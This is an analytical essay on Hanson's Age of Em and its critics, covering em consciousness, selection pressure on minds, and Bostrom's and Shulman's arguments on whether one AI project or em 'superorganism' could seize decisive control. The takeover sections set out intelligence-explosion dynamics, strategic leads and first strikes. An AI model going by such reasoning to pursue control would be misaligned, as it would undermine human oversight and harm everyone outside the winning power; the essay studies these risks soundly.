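Hanson mostly declines to discuss consciousness. Caplan's first Econlib post quotes him saying that people who talk about ems usually ask whether an em is conscious or whether it is "me", and that he will look at the social implications instead. Hanson then writes about ems as people, describing them as our descendants with "very human-like experiences". Caplan objects that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson treats this as mainly a complaint about his language.

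Caplan is right that the book assumes ems are conscious, but much of its analysis doesn't depend on that assumption. Wages, growth rates and the size of cities depend on what ems do, so ems that behaved exactly like people but felt nothing would produce the same economy. Hanson does need the assumption when he says that ems' lives are worth living.

In a later Econlib post (2016), Caplan argued that if AIs only simulate feelings, claims about their welfare are nonsense. He wrote that preferring a world with trillions of such AIs and no humans to the present one "could well be the greatest normative error ever made". This resembles Bostrom's Disneyland, but on Caplan's view it would arrive with the first ems, without generations of competition.

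Caplan thinks thoughts and feelings require a biological brain. In an earlier Econlib post, he said that studying a brain can't show that a program simulating it would be conscious, any more than it can show that pouring the program on a fire would put the fire out. In a 2016 comment on Econlib, Hanson called it a "bizarrely numerological moral theory" to care only about creatures made of atoms with a certain number of protons.

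The fire example shows that a simulation lacks some properties of the original, but a simulated calculator really does add. The unsettled question is whether consciousness carries over to a simulation as addition does. Another commenter asked what difference it would make to replace brain cells with chips that did the same job. If a surgeon swapped one cell at a time, the patient would keep talking and acting as before, and it is hard to say when the feelings would stop. This is a good reason to take em consciousness seriously, but it assumes that a chip can do everything important that a neuron does, which Caplan denies.

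A faithful emulation still has a better claim to consciousness than an AI of arbitrary design. When a woman says that her tooth hurts, something in her brain makes her say it, and an accurate emulation copies that cause. Someone who thinks her em feels nothing has to believe that the same process produces the same words without the pain. A chatbot can produce the same sentence because people wrote similar ones in its training text, so the sentence is much weaker evidence of pain.

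This argument gets weaker with each change to the em, because it depends on the em working like a brain that we know to be conscious. Nobody knows which features of a brain produce experience, so an engineer who cuts 5% of the model to save on hardware can't tell whether the em needed that 5% to be conscious. Asking the em would become a less reliable test over time, since employers would keep whichever versions worked well, including any that still described feelings they no longer had.

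One of Caplan's readers, Tom West, thought that anyone able to emulate a brain would remove its self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson answered that we don't know of a "self-awareness" part that can be cut out while the rest keeps working. West agreed, but said this was because neuroscience is still so far from emulating a brain, and that an em society would have an unlimited supply of minds to experiment on. Hanson's answer seems good enough for the first ems, but it is much less reassuring about ems who live after centuries of such experiments.

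### Alexander on tweaked workers

In his 2014 essay on Hanson and Bostrom, Alexander wrote that he tends to think Hanson is crazy for seeing a Malthusian em world as not so bad. He argued that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must remove everything that isn't productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. He read Bostrom as agreeing and adding consciousness to the list.

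The rest of the Slate Star Codex essay imagines the end state as a soup of tiny, fast agents acting on reflex. Patterns in the soup might copy themselves and evolve into new living things, which would see the soup as ordinary physics. Alexander admits this part is "total crackpottery", and the new life would not preserve anything humans care about now. His timescale is more useful. He imagines some agents still giving up profit for principle during the first million years, whereas Hanson's era lasts only a year or two.

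By 2016 Alexander expected the damage much sooner. Hanson's book had suggested that ems might suppress their sexuality with mind tweaks that work like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch. Alexander replied that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already does this, and that he'd expect such tweaks "about ten minutes after" the age of em began.

Simulated stimulants worry Alexander more. Drugs like Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and harm the body. An em has no body, its employer can apply the effect to only some parts of its brain, and a saved copy can replace any mind that goes wrong. Employers would therefore have little reason not to dose every em all the time, and workers might become unable to let their thoughts drift. Employers could also control their workers' reward centers, the parts of the brain that make things feel good. Alexander considers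 this worse than slavery, because a slave can at least want to be somewhere else. An em with both changes might never think, or want to think, about anything except its current task.

He sees almost no interesting difference between such a world and an economy with no people in it. His example of an economy without people starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots. Its shareholders become banks run by algorithms, and its customers become trucks carrying raw materials to other companies like it. If every firm did the same, the economy could keep growing and even reach other planets, but it would be "utterly pointless".

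Many readers questioned this, and Alexander partly retreated in *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex. The first companies exist to sell things to humans, later ones sell to those companies, and humans own the shares at the bottom of the chain. A steel company and a mining-robot company could in theory buy only from each other forever, but nobody would have a reason to pay for such a loop, so it would have to arise by accident. Each step in a long chain of suppliers could also move production a little further from what humans want.

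This seems right as long as humans remain the final owners and customers, but Hanson's economy is less clearly tied to them. When a reader of Caplan's post asked what ems would produce and why, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means things such as computers, energy and cooling. This is no more pointless than peasants growing their own food if ems are conscious, but if they aren't, most of the economy is hardware whose earnings pay for more hardware.

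### Are our values provincial?

Alexander grants that we would have horrified our ancestors, much as the em world horrifies us, and that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to ems who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. But he asks whether we can admit that our values are "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them no matter what because they are ours. He also thinks that people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value are picturing only values slightly more progressive than their own. He cites a story set in an ordinary science-fiction future where rape is legal. Readers of the story were angry at the author for even imagining this.

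This is a reasonable answer to Hanson's advice to study our descendants before disowning them. We can study them carefully, understand how our own values arose, and still prefer our values. But the same answer could have justified every earlier generation in fighting for its own customs, including many that we are glad to have lost, so it can't show that our values are better.

Hanson asks critics to look at the new era from the point of view of its typical residents. Critics can't do this for Bostrom's first scenario, the Disneyland with no children, because its residents aren't conscious. Alexander's argument therefore matters most for the all-work scenario, where the workers are conscious and may even approve of their lives.

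### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underestimates how useful human behavior is. He pointed out that the people we most admire tend to be workaholics, and argued that the benefits of taking breaks don't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind can find hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who only do the task in front of them often lose out to those who cultivate relationships and play office politics, and love and sex can help people form those relationships. These behaviors and the brain functions behind them evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start from scratch.

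The general argument is convincing for jobs like research or management, but two of the examples are shaky. One is sex, since Hanson himself writes in *The Age of Em* that it is possible that tweaks could greatly reduce the desire for sex and romance without making ems less productive, and that many of the most productive ems would accept them.

Competition could also eliminate breaks from work. Hanson estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores 1% a minute, so people need to spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks. For short tasks, an employer could instead swap in a rested copy every hour, so that no working copy ever took a break. Fatigue would then reduce output by about 3% on average.

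He also concedes that he is not offering "any long term assurances" and that it's reasonable to worry about what we will lose. He claims that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early em era. Whether that holds for even a year or two depends on how quickly better versions appear and spread. A commenter pointed out that any company would switch to an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power, so finding such improvements would be very profitable.

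Suppose a round of copying takes three days and the ratio of stripped-down ems to ordinary ones grows by 10% each round. Starting from equal numbers, stripped-down ems would outnumber ordinary ones a thousand to one in about seven months. With a 1% advantage, this would take nearly six years, by which time Hanson's era is over. Employers who could see the savings might switch much faster than in either case.

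Research would be fast too, because the researchers would be fast ems, and Alexander notes that they could test each tweak on thousands of identical copies. Repurposing old brain functions is easier than replacing them only until someone understands them well enough to build substitutes. Hanson's reply therefore works for the first ems but gives little reason to expect human-like minds to last.

### Does selection favor conscious minds?

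Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), treats both of Bostrom's scenarios as cases of a general rule that selection removes whatever a new environment makes unnecessary. His example is an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The RNA that copied fastest came to dominate, and after 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220 because it no longer had to do anything except reproduce. An em has to work to support itself, so it would lose only what its jobs don't require, and the experiment doesn't show whether that includes consciousness.

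Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that machines can do without at least one part of consciousness, experiential awareness, which is the ability to distinguish the "here and now" from the past and from imagined futures. An animal planning its next move imagines a predator with some of the same brain circuits it uses to see one, and those circuits can automatically set off a fight-or-flight response. The animal therefore has to know whether the predator is real. They conclude that a designed machine, which has no such reflexes, could have any level of intelligence without this awareness.

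If Sritriratanarak and Garcia are right, an em would need the awareness too, until engineers removed the reflexes it inherits as a copy of an evolved brain. An AI designed from scratch might never need it. This fits Bostrom's worry well, but the argument is about what designers could do, and it doesn't show that minds without awareness would be cheaper or more productive. Sritriratanarak and Garcia also take no position on whether the awareness they describe involves any feeling, which is what matters for welfare.

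Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion about today's language models for a different reason. He argues that values come from organisms having to maintain themselves or die, and that natural selection shaped their drives around this need. A language model produces outputs for people and has no body to keep alive, so he thinks it lacks the vulnerability that feeling requires. On this view, a world that replaced its people with such systems would be empty in Bostrom's sense.

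But Bostrom's competitors, unlike a chatbot waiting for a prompt, have to earn the rent on their hardware or stop running, and the ones that do this best make more copies. On Heylighen's own account of where values come from, such selection might give machines drives of their own. Whether it would also give them feelings depends on how much feelings require a physical body, and the same question arises for an em that needs electricity but never food.

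Selection on present AI systems works mostly through training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the training objective the most salient pressure and says that others, such as developers and users discarding systems that perform badly, could matter more in future. These pressures all reward performance, so they would affect consciousness only as a side effect. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that warnings about AI evolution have been largely abstract, and describes an experiment that deliberately puts language-model agents under market selection. Such experiments can show which behaviors a market rewards, but researchers cannot yet tell whether it also rewards or removes consciousness, because they have no generally accepted way to detect consciousness in a machine.

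## Would many powers keep competing, or would one take control?

Selection can remove what people value only if rivals keep competing long enough. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that they might not, because one AI project could get so far ahead that it controls everyone else, and even a world of many powers could later come under the control of one. Hanson thinks no single project could get that far ahead.

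### How one project could get ahead

Bostrom writes the speed of an AI's improvement as dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort spent on improving it, and R is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point he calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.

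In one of Bostrom's examples, people put in a constant effort c and double the AI's ability, I, every 18 months. This requires recalcitrance, R, to fall as 1/I, so dI/dt = cI. Adding the AI's own effort gives dI/dt = (c + I)I. Starting from the crossover, where I = c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18. Ability reaches infinity at 18 months, which is impossible for a real machine, and Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration. The result depends heavily on how R changes. If R stays constant and the AI does all the work on itself, growth is only exponential.

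Whether one project takes control depends on how far behind its rivals are and how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom looks at six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites, and finds that the second country was between one month and five years behind the first. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts.

A slower takeoff could have the same result. Suppose each project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence in month 12, and its rival reaches the crossover in month 15.

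The leader might still choose not to take over. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to rule the world. Bostrom expects less restraint from an AI because it might value a tenfold gain in resources far more than a government would, and because it would have no fellow conspirators to fear. This is plausible for an AI built to maximize something without limit, but people might not build that kind of AI.

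### Can one project out-innovate the world?

After reading Bostrom's book in 2014, Hanson wrote that he couldn't see how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could take over within weeks. To him, "intelligence" just means being good at many mental tasks. Brains and computers do those tasks by combining modules, and a system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To outgrow the world, a project would have to improve most of its modules faster than everyone else put together. He thinks this would take far more innovation than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce.

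The rest of the world would also be improving and selling its software. If better software makes it easier to write more software, that helps rivals almost as much as the leader. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for its growth. Hanson compares Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines one blacksmith creating it alone and using it as a weapon.

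Hanson's argument about modules looks weaker now than it did in 2014. A single neural network can translate, write programs and do mathematics, and a better training method can improve all three at once. But several companies have built such networks within months of each other, at enormous expense, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a lone team racing ahead. His argument is also weaker if one company already owns a large share of the world's AI chips and is six months ahead.

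In *The Age of Em*, Hanson was more dismissive and wrote that a local intelligence explosion "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander objects in *Book Review* that, without the villain, the idea is only that some company or university builds an AI that can edit its own code, which then improves rapidly. He finds this no weirder than civilization passing from humans to ems in a year or two. Alexander is right that the joke isn't an argument, though Hanson had made a proper one in 2014.

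Hanson does make an exception for ems, because an emulation that almost works is nearly useless. The last missing piece could suddenly turn a failed experiment into a skilled worker that its owner can copy. Bostrom expects the technical progress toward emulation to be gradual and fairly easy to see coming. Both could be right, since rivals might watch the scans improve for years and still be unprepared for the month when copies start earning wages.

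### How an em era could end with one power

If many powers have ems, Bostrom thinks one of them could still take over when ems doing research invent self-improving AI. Getting ems a few days before a rival might hardly matter at first, but that lead could be decisive if ems think thousands of times faster than humans and develop the new AI within hours. Bostrom adds that this argument fails if ideas also spread thousands of times faster. An em spy running at 1,000 times human speed would have nearly three years of subjective time in each clock day to steal the design.

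Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition among ems could concentrate power without a new invention. He defines a superorganism as a group of related ems, each willing to end their own existence for the group's aims. Such a group could do short tasks with copies saved at their most productive moment, which he thinks might multiply output several times. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the others.

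These groups would also be unusually loyal. An employer could test one em exhaustively and copy it a billion times, then replace each copy before experience changed its values. Such a group could keep a valuable invention to itself without relying on patents, because no member would want to sell it.

Shulman thinks enough people would accept these terms. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that you would survive a teleporter that destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere. He admits that this result concerns an em's future copies and is little evidence that existing copies would die for each other. But an em that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to make them care about each other. If A is about to become B and C and wants both to do well, it would rather they didn't betray each other.

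Shulman also argues that a superorganism would be more willing to fight. If a first strike would destroy a rival but the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's members, ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would regard the loss mostly as lost hardware. At Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, it could return to its former size in a little over three months if enough industry survived to start rebuilding.

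The productivity argument is weaker than it seems. Hanson's ems already make spurs that end willingly, which means many rival groups would have the same advantage and none would pull ahead. Bostrom adds that the advantage shrinks if employers are allowed to delete ems without their consent, and that a group copied from one person has a narrower range of talents.

Loyalty seems more dangerous to competition. A government could make a trusted copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman points out that such a police force could protect a liberal constitution or enforce permanent totalitarianism. He concludes that superorganisms make a singleton easier to form, which raises the risk of a bad one and lowers the risk of endless competition.

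Several powers might also unite by treaty. Under Shulman's proposal, two hostile countries would each supply copies of emulations to joint inspection teams, whose members would watch one another and could send only short, public messages. The teams would regularly be reset to an earlier saved version, so they couldn't bring military secrets back.

Bostrom is less sure that inspection would get easier. A leader could order a secret weapons program, erase their memory of it, and pass a lie detector test. Bargaining might also get harder, because the first party able to make an irrevocable commitment could refuse any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains. He still sees no clear reason why the powers would take long to agree, if they are ever going to.

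AI designed from scratch might not need Shulman's theory of personal identity, since developers can try to give every copy the same goals. In a post introduced as wildly speculative, Beren (2026) suggests that easy communication and coordination could let AIs merge into a "supermind", and perhaps a singleton, where human organizations get too unwieldy. This reasonably extends Shulman's argument, but it depends on developers being able to reliably give AIs the same goals.

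### Will ems or AI come first?

Hanson expected ems in roughly a century and human-level AI much later. He had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander reports that Hanson concluded it would take at least 400 years.

In *Book Review*, Alexander objects that Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within 50 years. Yet Hanson doesn't seem to have asked any neuroscientists when emulation would arrive, relying instead on a few enthusiastic futurists. Alexander also doubts the constant rate, since a bigger economy would put more money into AI. Hanson had answered that progress rises much less than proportionately with funding, but his source was a study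 of government spending on crop research.

Alexander's best argument is that engineers usually build a machine that does a job long before they can copy the animal that does it. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' plane didn't flap its wings. He noted in 2016 that researchers were still struggling to simulate a worm with a few hundred neurons.

Ten years after *The Age of Em* was published, researchers have got as far as mapping a fly's brain. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and other partners made the map, which covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 500,000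 times as many.

Programmers soon posted videos in which the fly seemed to play computer games. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run the whole way from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber video said the system was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others.

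Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at this level of detail. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and manually correcting the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. AI is making the correction much cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that mapping will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, would still cost about $86 billion.

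A map is also far from a working em. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a LessWrong post drafted with an AI model's help, points out that most current simulations keep the strength of each connection fixed. An em built this way couldn't learn or form new memories, and might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. To let it learn, researchers need to know how connections change over hours and days, but the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue, so researchers can't image it twice.

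The LessWrong post estimates that one em running at human speed would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. It puts the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 at 40 million H100-equivalents, which could run only 2,000 ems. If a chip rents for an assumed $2 an hour, one em would cost about $350 million a year, while the bookkeeper who undercut human wages in the earlier example cost $3,000.

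The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes emulation as "likely a few decades away". AI designed from scratch already programs skillfully and proves new mathematical theorems, so Hanson's assumption that such AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive now looks very unlikely.

This weakens Hanson's scenario more than Bostrom's. Wages could still fall to the cost of hardware, because AI workers are as easy to copy as ems. But Hanson justified using ordinary social science by assuming that the workers would have human minds, and his claims about their love of work, breaks and friendships don't obviously apply to an AI. Ems could still follow soon after AI. The LessWrong post estimates that superintelligent AI would need at least about a year to produce the first em, since scanning and testing take time however clever the researchers are.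 By then AI would probably be doing most of the work, and ems might exist mainly because people wanted them to.

If AI arrives before ems, there will be no em era for a later AI breakthrough to end, as Bostrom suggested, but his main argument was about AI anyway. Which technology comes first doesn't settle whether one project will take control. Today's leading AI companies are close enough in capability that Hanson's doubts about one project winning look reasonable, though this could change quickly if AI takes over AI research and one company keeps the gains.

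### Could anyone steer the competition?

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom asks what could stop competition from eliminating eudaemonic agents. One option is to prevent any other kind of agent from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent random changes when an em is copied, but they can't prevent changes that happen as an em learns or rents new modules. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom thinks preventing all this might require a "fossilized" society that bans experiments and self-improvement, and he doesn't want to live in one.

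He prefers to change which agents prosper. A government could tax outsourced thinking and use the money to subsidize minds that keep their full range of abilities. If an ordinary em costs $3,000 a year and a stripped-down one does the same job for $2,700, a $300 tax removes the advantage. This wastes less than a ban, because firms can still outsource the tasks where outsourcing saves the most. Unconscious agents that don't threaten anyone could stay, much as other species live alongside humans and are often useful to them.

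Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents could simply pay for their own survival in a free market, and he gives three reasons for doubt:

- More productive rivals might steal their property, or persuade governments to pass laws that transfer it.
- Their own values might drift over time, or their descendants might not share them.
- A million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the far future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would spend the money on something else.

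The third reason is a standard public-goods problem, and the usual remedy is a tax. But a country that imposes the tax grows more slowly. Suppose two regions start with equal economies. One doubles its economy every 30 days, while a tax makes the other grow 10% more slowly. After a year the untaxed region's economy is 2.3 times as large, and after five years it is nearly 70 times as large. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could sustain such a policy, because it would have no rivals to fall behind. He adds that governments might abandon the policy much earlier if they could foresee the result.

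Hanson's objections are mostly about what control would require. Enforcing it would raise the same problems of surveillance and evasion as limiting copying. On his blog, he has also warned that a world government could decay, as old institutions tend to, with no healthier rival to replace it, or could adopt a disastrous policy that affected the whole world. His advice to study our descendants before disowning them also applies here, because a government that steers evolution has to decide in advance which descendants are acceptable.

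These are serious objections to a powerful world government, but Bostrom would count even a shared moral code as a singleton if everyone enforced it. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to accept but less informative, because almost any worldwide agreement that reliably limited competition would qualify. The practical disagreement is over how much power such an agreement needs.

Something weaker might be enough in some conditions. If defending territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it, the taxed region can fall far behind and still survive, though it will own a shrinking share of the world. Over the year or two that Hanson's era lasts, it would fall to between a half and a sixth of its rival's size, and a well-defended region could probably survive that. The tax would also be less of a disadvantage if stripped-down minds were only slightly more efficient. Neither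 condition would protect resources that nobody owns yet.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom cites a model of Hanson's in which, without a singleton, a race to colonize space would use up resources that everyone could have shared. Shulman explains that selection would favor colonists who use almost everything they find to reach the next place faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

Shulman also thinks it would be too late to form a singleton once colonists had dispersed in space. Waiting until just before then would give people time to learn which kinds of control work, but competition might already have given the ems who set up the singleton quite inhuman values. He therefore suggests choosing and testing the earliest ems for benevolence, so that any singleton they later form stays closer to what humans want.
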